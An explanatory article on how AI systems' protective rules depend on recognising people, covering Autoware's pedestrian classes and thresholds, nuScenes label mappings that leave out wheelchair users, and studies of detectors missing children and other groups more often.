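# Who counts as a human for an AI system's protective rules

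## How a rule that protects humans depends on recognising one

A protective rule is an instruction that makes a machine act, or refrain from acting, to keep people from harm. Cars brake for pedestrians, factory robots stop when a worker comes near, and developers can now tell a household robot in plain English not to injure anyone. Each rule contains a word such as "pedestrian", "worker" or "human", and another part of the system has to determine who fits that word. In a car, that part is usually a detector, a model that finds objects in sensor data and gives each one a location, a class and a confidence score. In some newer robots, it is a language model, which reads and writes text. If the system doesn't recognise a person as fitting the word, the rule doesn't protect them, however well it is written and however good the brakes are.

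### What the software tests

The US regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires most cars and light trucks built from September 2029 to brake automatically when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, at speeds between about 10 and 73 km/h. It defines the mannequin that stands in for a pedestrian during tests, but doesn't define "pedestrian". Manufacturers therefore have to supply a working meaning, which in practice is whatever the car's software labels as a pedestrian.

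One such rule is in Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles. Autoware's *Road User Stop* describes a module that stops the vehicle for people on or near the road ahead. Four switches determine which objects count. By default, the module counts pedestrians and bicycles but not motorcycles or objects of unknown type. It considers objects within one metre of the planned path, waits until an object has been there for a tenth of a second, and normally plans a stop five metres short of it.

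These switches act on a short message in the *ObjectClassification* format of ROS (the Robot Operating System), the framework through which Autoware's programs exchange data. The message holds a whole number and a probability between 0 and 1. The number 7 means pedestrian, 6 bicycle, 5 motorcycle and 0 unknown. So the English sentence becomes something like "if the number is 7 or 6 and the object is near the planned path, stop". If the number is wrong, the module can run as its programmers intended and the vehicle can still drive on. Autoware lists as a limitation that the module may fail to stop after a misclassification or a long loss of tracking.

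### From sensor to brake

Autoware's *Perception component design* describes a detector that takes input from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that returns a three-dimensional cloud of points). The detector's output for each object includes a class from a fixed list of twelve: unknown, car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, animal, hazard, and two for things that a car can safely drive over or under. The detector must therefore put a person on a kick scooter in one of these classes or output nothing for them.

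The software then discards every detection whose score falls below a confidence threshold. The defaults in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* are 0.35 for the standard lidar detector and 0.2 for a camera-only alternative. If the lidar detector scores a pedestrian at 0.34, the software discards that detection, and later programs have no record of a pedestrian there unless another detector finds them. Scores from different models need not share a scale, so the lower camera threshold does not show that the camera detector is less likely to miss a pedestrian.

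A detector of this kind processes each frame separately, and the tracker connects the frames. The tracker predicts where each known object should now be, matches new detections to those predictions, updates the matched objects, drops old ones and adds new ones. Each object gets an identity number and a tracking history, the stored past positions from which the software estimates speed and direction. The tracker can carry an object through a short gap when one detector loses it. If the matching fails, the same person can reappear under a new number with no tracking history.

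Path prediction uses the tracked objects and the lanes of a digital map to estimate where each object will go. An object's class can matter again here. For example, Autoware's *map based prediction* lists a minimum speed for applying the method in general and a separate speed setting for crosswalk users.

Autoware's *Crosswalk* describes a module that stops the car only for objects of the enabled types whose predicted path enters an area around the crossing. The module compares how long the car and the pedestrian will each take to reach the point where their paths meet. With the margins in Autoware's illustration, a car three seconds away goes first if the pedestrian needs more than seven seconds to get there. A pedestrian five metres from that point who walks at one metre per second needs five seconds, so the car stops. If the tracker estimates their speed at half the true value, the predicted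 time is ten seconds and the car drives on, even though every program has labelled the pedestrian correctly.

A car may still avoid a person it has not labelled. Besides labelling objects, Autoware runs a program that picks out all points belonging to obstacles, from walls to pedestrians, and the vehicle must steer clear of these obstacles or stop in front of them. Another program groups lidar points into objects without labelling them. But an unlabelled person does not get the treatment reserved for people, such as the car yielding before they step into its lane.

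### When the rule is in English

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. Roboticists explained in 2009 that they could not build in such laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" (recounted in Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*). Language models have removed that obstacle. Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, begin a model's input with a list of written rules, which they call a constitution, followed by an image, a sentence of context and a proposed instruction. The model must then answer whether the instruction violates the rules.

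One of the contexts describes a recycling robot at a public bin with a curious young child beside it. The instruction is to ignore the child and crush the trash. The text includes the word "child", so a model that links that word to its rules about humans can apply them. If the context mentioned only a bin, the model would have to find the child in the picture. Such a system may have no class list and no number 7. It still has to classify someone as human before the rule can apply to them, but this happens inside the model, where an engineer cannot read the result from a message.

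In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of using models to decide whether an autonomous vehicle should stop for a pedestrian. In the first, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, described a street scene in at most five sentences, and a language model made the decision without access to anything the description omitted. In the second, the vision-language model received the image itself and was asked whether the vehicle should stop, with a one-word answer of yes or no. The researchers took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its decision. The yield rate is the share of scenes in which the decision is to stop for the pedestrian.

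A model that answers "no" when asked whether it will stop for a pedestrian may have failed to recognise the pedestrian, or may have recognised them and not yielded. For the image tests, Yoldas and colleagues therefore first asked the model whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether stopping was both required and sufficient for a safe crossing. They kept only the scenes where the answers were yes. This makes a failure to recognise the pedestrian a less likely explanation for a refusal to stop, though it relies on the model's own account of the scene.

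### Hits, misses and false alarms

To measure how often a detector fails, researchers need pictures in which human annotators have already marked the pedestrians. The mark is a bounding box, a rectangle around the person (in three-dimensional data, a cuboid). The detector produces boxes too, and the evaluation compares the two sets by their overlap, the "intersection over union":

overlap = area that both boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

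A detector's box usually counts as a hit if it overlaps the true box around a person by 50%, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box sits 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 4,000 pixels out of 6,000. The overlap is 67%, so the person counts as found. At 20 pixels, the overlap drops to 43% and the same person counts as missed. Papers differ on whether an overlap of exactly 50% is enough, as when the detector's box covers only the upper half of the true box. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a hit, while *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts it as a miss because it requires more than 50%.

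The miss rate is the share of people present whom the detector fails to find:

miss rate = missed ÷ (found + missed)

The miss-rate gap is one group's miss rate minus another's, in percentage points. Papers often report it as Equal Opportunity Difference, but the sign convention varies. Khoshkdahan and colleagues subtract the majority's miss rate from the minority's, so a positive number means that the detector misses the minority more. Li and colleagues use the share of people found instead, and subtract the privileged group's share from the disadvantaged group's, so a negative number means that the detector misses the disadvantaged group more.

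Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 finds 90 of 100 people in group A and 80 of 100 in group B. The miss rates are 10% and 20%, a gap of 10 points. If engineers lower the threshold to 0.3 and the detector finds 95 and 90, the miss rates fall to 5% and 10%. The gap halves to 5 points, but the detector still misses people in group B twice as often as people in group A. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without both miss rates and the threshold used to measure them.

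Lowering the threshold also produces more boxes where there is no person, perhaps 60 in the same pictures instead of 10. Such a box is called a false positive. It leads to a false alarm, a protective action taken when no person is in danger, only if the rule acts on it. In an example from Autoware's crosswalk documentation, the perception software mistakes a tree or pole for a pedestrian and the car stops suddenly. The American standard also limits false alarms. In a test with a steel plate on the road, the system may not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce.

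Researchers cannot break false positives down by group in the same way because, as Khoshkdahan and colleagues point out, a box around a lamppost has no age or skin tone. Li and colleagues also labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden by anything, so an apparent false positive might contain a real pedestrian whom nobody had labelled. The same restriction affects miss rates, which leave out anyone who was not labelled.

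### Four ways to lose protection

None of Autoware's twelve classes names wheelchair users or scooter riders. Developers can include them under "pedestrian", but annotators then have to label them that way consistently. If annotators leave them out, a detector can miss them and still get a perfect score, because the test data has no boxes marking them, and the rule will not protect them. More training on the same labels or a lower threshold will not fix this, because the problem is how the category is defined. Someone has to decide that these people belong in the category, change the class list or the annotation instructions, and retrain the detector.

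A detector sometimes fails to report a person who plainly belongs in one of its categories. This is an error, and the remedies are technical, such as more varied training pictures, a second sensor or a lower detection threshold. Autoware, for instance, offers an optional short-range detector that divides space into cells of 16 centimetres instead of 32, mainly to catch nearby pedestrians and cyclists.

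**The software mislabels people or loses track of them.** Design choices determine how much harm these errors do. Under Autoware's default settings, a pedestrian mislabelled as a bicycle still triggers the road-user stop, but a cyclist mislabelled as a motorcycle does not. When tracking fails, Autoware keeps the lost object for two seconds. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its software had repeatedly changed the pedestrian's label. Miss rates from single images are a poor guide to such failures because they count both a wrong label and a missing detection as misses, and don't capture broken tracks at all. Engineers can reduce the harm by preserving the tracking history when a label changes, or by letting similar labels trigger the same action.

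A system can recognise a person and still give them less protection, sometimes because a designer wrote the difference into the rule. At crossings with traffic lights, Autoware has an option to ignore a pedestrian who newly appears in the data and is standing still, because trees and poles can be mistaken for pedestrians. A real person standing still fits the same description if the system has just lost and regained track of them. The module can also stop yielding after a set time to someone who waits at the kerb without moving, which may be hard on a person who needs longer to set off. Both are matters of definition, because the software does what its developers specified, and the remedy is to rewrite the rule and accept more false alarms or longer waits. A language model can treat two pedestrians differently without anyone having specified it. Yoldas and colleagues tested for this by taking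 written street scenes and changing only the description of the pedestrian, so that any change in the stopping decision had to come from the description. If the decision changes where the traffic situation gives no reason for it, most people would call that an error. The correction then has to be made in the model or the text it receives, since the written rule already covers both pedestrians.

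## Label lists that decide who is a pedestrian

A detector learns what a pedestrian is from examples people have labelled. Someone writes labelling instructions, annotators draw boxes around the objects in a recording and name them, and engineers sort those names into the shorter class list the detector uses. Any of these steps can leave a group of people out of the "pedestrian" class before training starts.

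The customer who orders the labels usually writes the instructions. *Annotation Instructions*, a help page from the labelling company Kognic, describes how a customer picks the classes, such as cars and pedestrians, and can add guidelines on details, such as leaving side mirrors out of the box around a car. *Mixed Signals*, a lidar dataset from three vehicles and a roadside unit, was published with the form its creators filled in for the annotators. The form also lists the labelling company's defaults for questions a customer leaves open. It has two different answers on unclear objects: leave them unlabelled, or put them in an "unsure" category. Its section on edge cases contains no instructions, so an annotator who comes across an unusual road user may have to guess, and the detector then learns from that guess.

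### How nuScenes sorts people

The best-documented example is nuScenes, one of the most widely used datasets in self-driving research. Caesar and colleagues published its label list and annotator instructions along with the data (*nuScenes*, 2020). Two cars recorded 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that annotators at Scale AI then labelled two frames per second and gave every object one of 23 classes. Scale AI did not document its quality checks. The nuScenes team did its own, checking the class of every tracked object and watching rendered videos of each scene, which revealed several missing labels.

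Seven of the 23 labels begin with "human.pedestrian". For the detection challenge, the makers mapped four of them to one class, "pedestrian", and the other three to "void", which the benchmark does not score. The mapping below is from the supplement to *nuScenes*, and the counts are from *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that summarises the dataset. Scale AI gives the same count for adults.

| Label under "human.pedestrian" | Boxes | Class in the detection challenge |
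|---|---|---|
| adult | 208,240 | pedestrian |
| construction worker | 9,161 | pedestrian |
| child | 2,066 | pedestrian |
| stroller | 1,072 | void |
| police officer | 727 | pedestrian |
| wheelchair | 503 | void |
| personal mobility (scooters, skateboards and the like) | 395 | void |

Training software uses a lookup table to convert detailed labels into broader ones. In OpenMMLab's toolkit for training detectors, *Source code for mmdet3d.datasets.nuscenes_dataset* has an entry that converts "human.pedestrian.adult" to "pedestrian".

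Caesar and colleagues explain that they merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten classes. Construction workers, children and police officers each have fewer than 10,000, but they stayed in because the dataset's makers considered them similar enough to adults to merge. Strollers were left out despite having more annotations than police officers, so rarity alone doesn't explain the choice. Strollers, wheelchairs and personal mobility devices have 1,970 annotations between them, nearly as many as children. Merging them too would have enlarged the pedestrian class by less than 1%.

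Wheelchair users and children in strollers could reasonably be treated differently from people walking, because a person in a wheelchair has a different outline and a box around a stroller may contain more cart than child. The small amount of wheelchair data is also a reason not to score wheelchair users separately, but it doesn't explain leaving them out of "pedestrian". Someone who stays in view for a whole scene gets about 40 boxes, so the 503 wheelchair boxes could show as few as 13 people, and a separate score would have been very noisy.

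### What happens to a prediction on a void object

A detector can lose points for finding a person in a void class. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, evaluated a system under the official nuScenes protocol. The protocol counts a predicted box as correct if its centre lies close enough to that of a labelled object of the same class, and it averages the results over four distance limits, from half a metre to four metres. Detections outside the ten classes count as false positives. Deniz and Koçyiğit give the example of police vehicles, which are also void, so a system loses points for putting a visually correct box on one.

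By the same rule, a "pedestrian" box on a wheelchair user is a false positive, unless a scored pedestrian, such as a helper walking behind the chair, is within the matching distance and not already matched to another box. A detector that misses the wheelchair user altogether is not penalized.

The penalty is small, because there are only 503 wheelchair boxes against 220,194 in the merged pedestrian class. The effect on training probably matters more. Detectors usually learn to treat anything without a box as background, so if engineers drop the void labels, training makes the detector less likely to report wheelchair users. It may still detect them, because their heads, torsos and arms look like those of other pedestrians.

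The nuScenes evaluation ignores bicycle racks because annotators did not box each bicycle in a rack, so a detector could correctly report one and have no label to match. Ignoring the areas around wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices in the same way would remove the penalty for detecting the people in or on them, though it still would not reward a detector for doing so.

A benchmark's class list also affects what researchers build. Deniz and Koçyiğit used SAM3, a model that takes a short phrase and outlines everything in a picture that matches it, so their system needs no fixed class list. They gave it thirteen phrases, one for each of the ten scored classes plus "excavator", "bulldozer" and "flatbed trailer", which they added because the general terms for those vehicles worked less well. They could easily have added "person in a wheelchair" too. But the nuScenes rules would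 have counted the extra detections as false positives, which gives anyone trying to rank higher on the leaderboard a reason to leave that phrase out.

### Children inside the pedestrian score

Merging children with adults keeps them in the protected category, but then the score shows almost nothing about how well the detector finds them. Children make up 0.9% of the boxes in the merged class. Suppose a detector misses 10% of everyone else. If it misses half of the children, its overall miss rate is 10.4%. If it misses every single child, the figure is still only 10.8%:

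overall miss rate = (0.9906 × 10%) + (0.0094 × 100%) = 10.8%

An engineer comparing two detectors would hardly notice the difference. Other driving datasets have the same problem as nuScenes. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes relabelling more than 90,000 people in common driving datasets. Children were about 1% of them overall and 2.7% in KITTI, the dataset with the highest share. Wheelchairs and personal mobility devices each averaged less than 1%.

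Ma, Peri and colleagues object to the merged score for this reason in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (2023). They retrained existing detectors on 18 finer classes and scored each class by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false detections. CenterPoint, a well-known lidar detector, scored 0.1 on children.

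The "child" score counts a child as missed even if the detector finds them but labels them "adult". Ma and colleagues found that detectors most often confused rare kinds of pedestrian with adults. Their best system combined CenterPoint's lidar boxes with labels from a camera detector and scored 29.2 on the rarest classes, which include objects such as debris as well as people. When they replaced the camera detector's output with human-drawn boxes and labels, the score rose to 73.6. The system discards camera boxes that match no lidar box, so CenterPoint must already have located many of these rare objects, and much of the difficulty lay in labeling them.

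For a rule that brakes for pedestrians, calling a child an adult does no harm. Ma and colleagues consider this error much better than not detecting the child, and propose an additional score that is more lenient about confusions between similar classes. A merged class therefore makes sense for the braking rule, but there is still no separate count of the children whom the detector fails to find under any pedestrian label. nuScenes already has the fine labels needed for that count. Ma and colleagues also trained detectors to give each object three labels, such as "child", "pedestrian" and "object". A car could brake for anything labeled "pedestrian" and leave more room for anything labeled "child", since children may move less predictably than adults.

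The nuScenes team wanted a single score because of how researchers had used KITTI, an earlier dataset that ranked detectors separately by class and difficulty. Fong and colleagues recall that most researchers compared results only on cars of medium difficulty. The main nuScenes score averages over all ten classes, so a team can't ignore bicycles, but it can still ignore children because they are not one of those classes.

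### Other definitions of a person

Other datasets define pedestrians differently. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* lists 26 scored categories for the Argoverse 2 dataset. A pedestrian there is a "person that is not driving or riding in/on a vehicle", whether walking, standing, sitting or prone. Bicyclists, motorcyclists and people on wheeled devices such as skateboards have their own categories, as do wheelchairs and strollers. A detector's failures on wheelchairs can therefore show up in its results. But a rule that names only "pedestrian" would leave out the people in these other categories, so its author has to list those categories too.

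Argoverse defines a wheelchair as a chair for someone "who is unable to walk". Annotators can't tell from a recording whether someone is able to walk, and many wheelchair users can walk short distances. The category also includes slow seated scooters not meant for the road. The definition describes the chair and doesn't specify whether an empty one counts. This matters because a protective rule should make a vehicle stop for a person but need not make it yield to an empty chair.

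*Mixed Signals* defines pedestrians as "individuals traveling on foot", and none of its ten categories names wheelchairs. An annotator could label a wheelchair user as a pedestrian anyway, or use "portable personal mobility vehicle", a category meant for electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways. The published definitions group mopeds with motorcycles, but the annotators' table groups them with Segways. A parent pushing a stroller gets one box for both, labelled as a pedestrian. That keeps the child within the protected category, but nobody can use the labels to check whether a detector finds the stroller when the parent lets go of it.

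Kitware's *DIVA Annotation Definitions for MEVA Data* (2020) has the broadest wording, defining a person as "an individual human being". MEVA is a collection of surveillance video for recognising activities, and annotators draw boxes around people only while they take part in one of 37 listed activities, such as opening a door, sitting down or talking on the phone. Lying still is not on the list, so someone who has collapsed and lies alone on the ground may get no box, even though they meet the definition.

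How a dataset labels **riders** depends heavily on its purpose. MEVA's annotators track a cyclist and the bicycle separately and count a child in a bicycle seat as a second person, but they draw one box around a motorcycle and its rider and label it a vehicle. In *Mixed Signals*, the box around a bicycle or motorcycle includes the rider. In nuScenes, annotators record the rider as an attribute of the cycle, and 7,331 bicycle and motorcycle boxes are marked "with rider". Software that reads only the class would treat these the same as parked cycles.

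A braking system has less need to detect people inside cars, since it should avoid hitting the car anyway. Argoverse excludes them from "pedestrian", and *Mixed Signals* includes them in the vehicle's box. MEVA's annotators label people seen through vehicle windows, which suits footage used to determine who got into which car.

Pictures and reflections of people can cause false alarms. *Mixed Signals* instructs annotators to leave reflections unlabelled, but neither its instructions nor Argoverse's definitions mention mannequins. When Deniz and Koçyiğit gave SAM3 the word "person", it also outlined figures on advertising billboards. Changing the word to "pedestrian" brought the results closer to actual road users. Someone still has to choose the words carefully when a system uses ordinary words as categories. If the model applies "pedestrian" only to people on foot, it will miss people who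 aren't.

Datasets are less consistent about people lying down. Argoverse explicitly includes them. In nuScenes, 13,939 boxes have the attribute "sitting or lying down", about 6% of the boxes with a pedestrian posture or movement attribute. The attribute doesn't distinguish someone sitting on a bench from someone lying in the road, so a researcher who wants to test detectors on people who have fallen would have to sort the images by hand.

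Some benchmarks use much shorter lists. Waymo's *2D Detection* describes a challenge that ranks detectors by their average result on vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. TU Delft's *Submission Format* specifies that only cars, pedestrians and cyclists count towards the score on a dataset from Delft. A short list can still cover everyone if the instructions assign every kind of road user to one of the classes, but the class names alone don't show whether the instructions do this.

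### Wheelchairs as vehicles in a simulation standard

Standards bodies can move people between categories too. ASAM, an industry association, maintains OpenSCENARIO XML, a file format in which engineers describe traffic situations for a driving simulator. Version 1.3 had three kinds of pedestrian: "pedestrian", "animal" and "wheelchair". In the release candidate for version 1.4, ASAM's *Enumeration PedestrianCategory* keeps "animal" but marks "wheelchair" as deprecated. The "wheelchair" label still works, but engineers should stop using it and instead create a vehicle of the category "wheelchair". ASAM's only explanation is that it has harmonised the terms across its related standards.

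Grouping wheelchairs with vehicles makes some sense as a description of how they move. A wheelchair rolls, and its user can't sidestep as someone on foot can. Simulators already model wheeled motion for vehicles, so a simulated wheelchair in that group may follow a more realistic path, which would make the test of a driving system more realistic too.

Safety rules and tests often select people by the word "pedestrian". A test that places every available type of pedestrian at a crossing would stop including wheelchair users once it adopts the new category, unless someone adds them back. Wheelchair users can also drop out of the driving software's pedestrian rules when a simulator passes its labels directly to that software. Autoware has no wheelchair class, so an engineer who connects the simulator to it has to translate "vehicle: wheelchair" into one of the existing classes. The road-user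 stop can work for the wheelchair user if the engineer chooses "pedestrian", but it will not work if they choose "car".

A simulator could store how something moves separately from whether it carries an unprotected person. Test authors could then give a wheelchair the motion of a vehicle and still require the car to yield to its user as it would to any pedestrian. OpenSCENARIO doesn't train detectors or control cars on the road, so any harm would come through tests that leave out wheelchair users. That omission would be easy to miss, because a car can pass every pedestrian test in the set without encountering a wheelchair user.

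### What public lists reveal about companies' cars

Public datasets are weak evidence about the class lists inside commercial vehicles. nuTonomy, which later became Motional, collected nuScenes with the same vehicles it had used for a self-driving taxi service in Singapore. But the ten classes and the cut-off of 10,000 annotations were chosen for scoring a public contest, and the company's taxis may have used a longer or shorter list. Customers of labelling companies such as Kognic specify their own classes and have no general duty to publish them.

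Companies can still use public data in their products. Fong and colleagues note that larger companies can buy commercial licences for nuScenes. A buyer gets all 23 labels and can add a line to the lookup table that maps "wheelchair" to "pedestrian", or it can copy the benchmark's mapping unchanged, omissions included. Outsiders can't tell which it did without seeing the company's mapping and labelling instructions. Autoware's list is public because the software is open source, and the four classes in Uber's test car became public through the investigation of a fatal crash.

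## Detection of children, darker-skinned people and women

Children, women and people with dark skin all belong to the pedestrian class in the usual label lists, so a detector that fails to find one of them has made an error. Since 2019, researchers have measured whether detectors make this error more often for some groups than for others. Each time, they have found that detectors miss children more often than adults. The best-known result on skin tone disappeared when the researchers revised their paper, but people still repeat the original figure.

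### Eight detectors and 20,000 pedestrians

The broadest of these tests is *Bias Behind the Wheel*, which Li and colleagues first released in August 2023 as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* and revised in 2024. They ran eight publicly available detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K, which is from American cities. Four detectors (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) find many kinds of object, and the other four (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet) are specialised for pedestrians. All eight date from 2021 or earlier, so their miss rates are not estimates for a car built in 2026.

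Two annotators separately judged the age and gender of the people in the pictures, and an arbitrator helped to settle disagreements. They labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, and 8,805 male and 7,265 female pedestrians. Only BDD100K had skin-tone labels, for 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people. These are the revised miss rates by age for five of the detectors, with the average for all eight:

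| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Children's rate ÷ adults' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average of all eight | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

The eight detectors vary widely around the average. Cascade R-CNN misses about one adult in twenty, while PRNet misses almost half. CSP has the smallest gap between adults and children, but it would be a poor choice for a street with children because it misses half of them, while Cascade R-CNN misses about a quarter.

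Every detector missed children more often than adults in every dataset. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 detector-dataset combinations, so its direction is in little doubt. Its size is less certain because the annotators judged age from appearance. If they sometimes mistook short adults for children or tall teenagers for adults, the "child" group would contain too many small figures, which are harder to detect.

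Women had an average miss rate of 21.52% and men 20.32%. That difference was not statistically significant.

### Night pictures

The average miss rate was higher at night than by day for both adults (37.72% versus 18.80%) and children (63.20% versus 41.25%), and the gap between them grew from 22.5 to 25.5 percentage points.

That increase is based on very few children. The published percentages are consistent with 71 children in the night pictures, of whom Faster R-CNN missed 24, or 33.8%. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 45%. In daylight, the same detector missed 25% of 520 children. The gap is therefore clear in daylight, but there is too little data to tell whether darkness widens it. The evidence for rain is even weaker, since the results seem to cover only 20 children.

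By day, the eight detectors missed women about as often as men, at average rates of 17.32% and 17.24%. At night, the averages were 36.57% for women and 33.20% for men. All eight missed women more often than men at night, and the difference was significant for six.

The 2026 magazine article *No, Waymos aren't racist*, in The Argument, suggests that this is statistical noise, because the researchers ran many tests without correcting for their number. The agreement among the eight detectors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all processed the same pictures. If the women in those pictures happened to be in darker places or darker clothes, all eight would show the effect. But the EuroCity night pictures alone contain 1,318 women and 1,265 men, which is not a small sample. Women's lower average height is not a good explanation either, since it should also produce a gap by day.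 The result needs repeating on other night pictures before anyone relies on it.

### How the skin-tone result changed

The first version of the paper reported average miss rates of 38.58% for dark-skinned people and 31.05% for light-skinned people, which The Argument quotes. The gap was 7.52 percentage points. In the revised version, the rates are 29.71% for dark-skinned people and 30.15% for light-skinned people, a gap of 0.44 points in the other direction. Three of the eight detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, and none missed dark-skinned people significantly more often.

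The revised paper gives no reason for the change, but the results by weather in both versions show where it happened. The miss rates below are for pictures without rain.

| Detector | First version: light skin | First version: dark skin | Revised: light skin | Revised: dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.50% | 33.68% | 4.19% | 3.47% |
| RetinaNet | 8.77% | 33.16% | 6.56% | 3.81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.74% | 2.95% | 4.59% | 2.60% |
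| Cascade R-CNN | 5.04% | 2.78% | 3.93% | 2.60% |
| CSP | 52.90% | 57.12% | 53.05% | 57.02% |

YOLOX and RetinaNet accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the original average gap in these pictures. In the revision, their miss rates for dark-skinned people fell by about 30 percentage points, while none of the other six detectors' miss rates changed by much more than one point for either group. Even in the first version, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed dark-skinned people less often than light-skinned people, so the average gap never described detectors in general.

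The Argument guesses that the researchers switched to a better image configuration. That would fit the general improvement in YOLOX, whose miss rate for adults in dry weather fell from 28.30% to 10.45%. It doesn't easily explain why the miss rate fell by only two points for light-skinned people but by thirty for dark-skinned people. A mistake in processing one group's pictures would also fit the numbers, but the paper confirms neither explanation. Each version of the paper links to its own public repository of code and results, so someone could compare them.

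The finding on children held up in the same revision. The average gap between children and adults was 19.67 points in the first version and 20.14 in the second. For YOLOX in dry weather, the gap grew from 24.4 points to 29.5 because the detector improved more for adults. The finding is more credible because it persisted through such a large change in the detectors' performance.

The original skin-tone figure reached many more people than the correction. King's College London announced it in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), about two weeks after the paper appeared, and the page has no note about the revision. Li and colleagues had removed the skin-tone claim from their summary by April 2024, but *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a study of detection in bad weather, repeated the original finding that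 June. In 2026, The Atlantic wrote that autonomous vehicles are less able to detect people of color. The Argument traced that claim to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, which had mentioned "studies" without linking to any. The King's College paper was the closest match The Argument's writer could find.

### What the 2019 skin-tone study measured

The other study behind such claims is *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019). It divided pedestrians in BDD100K into lighter-skinned (types 1 to 3) and darker-skinned (types 4 to 6) groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point medical scale of how easily skin burns. Annotators often disagreed about small figures, so the study kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels (for example, 70 pixels wide and 143 tall). This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned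 people in the test pictures.

Wilson and colleagues scored eight versions of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, by average precision. When a box had to overlap the true one by 75% to count as correct, the average score was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. When the required overlap was the usual 50%, the averages were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

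For a rule that depends only on whether a person is there, the 50% figure matters more. An inaccurate box can still do harm if later software uses its edges to work out where the person is standing. Some of the inaccuracy may come from the labels. Boxes around people in BDD100K often include umbrellas and suitcases, while the general photo collection used to train the eight models labels those separately, so a model can locate the person well and still fail the 75% test.

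Wilson and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because darker-skinned people appeared in harder pictures. After they removed everyone who was partly hidden, the scores at 75% overlap rose, but there was still a gap between lighter-skinned people (74.6) and darker-skinned people (62.1). They also tested the effect of time of day, using a Faster R-CNN model that they had trained on BDD100K. By day, the score was again higher for lighter-skinned people, at 63.9 against 58.4. At night, the order reversed, but only 15 of the night pedestrians had darker skin.

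The whole test set is small for this comparison. The researchers calculated that a score for the darker-skinned group could be off by 17 points, and one for the lighter-skinned group by 8. To confirm a true gap of 5 points, they would have needed about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. They point out that the gap kept appearing across models and training settings, which makes chance variation in training an unlikely cause. An unusual sample of people could still explain the gap, because most of those tests used the same pictures.

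The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The revised results from Li and colleagues use 50% overlap, the level at which Wilson and colleagues had already found almost no difference. The studies also use the same data. The counts of 2,724 and 789 people exactly match the 2019 training-set labels, which cover only large boxes. So neither study provides much information about dark-skinned people farther away, who take up fewer pixels.

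Skin tone can still affect other kinds of detector. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 pictures by perceived ethnicity and sex to test face detectors, which performed notably worse on the faces of Black people. This doesn't apply directly to cars, because a face is mostly skin, whereas a pedestrian detector can also use clothing, legs and the outline of the body. The result would matter for a robot that relied on face detection to decide whether a person was present. It also counts against The Argument's broader remark that such disparities don't seem to exist in good modern systems.

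### Why detectors miss children

Detectors older than those Li and colleagues tested also tended to miss children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 of these earlier methods on the INRIA Person Dataset, a collection of urban photographs. Twenty-seven had higher miss rates for children, including all of the 24 most accurate. The average gap was about 4 percentage points across all 33 methods and 7 across the 24 most accurate. Twenty-four of the 33 methods also missed women more often than men, but the average difference was only about one percentage point and was not statistically significant.

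This study has limits, most of which Brandão lists. One person assigned all the labels, and the photographs were not taken from cars. Only about 41 of the 589 people (7%) were children. The statistical test compared results across methods that had all processed those same children, so it shows that the methods tended to fail in the same direction, but not how well 41 children represent children in general.

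**Size** is the most obvious explanation. Li and colleagues found that children tend to have smaller boxes than adults, and that the people detectors miss tend to have smaller boxes than the people they find. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because children may also be harder to detect for other reasons, such as their unusual postures when they run, play or bend down to pick things up. Brandão used only people near the camera to limit the effect of small boxes, and still found a gap. But a nearby child also has a smaller box than a nearby adult. To separate size from other causes, researchers would have to compare children and adults whose boxes have the same height.

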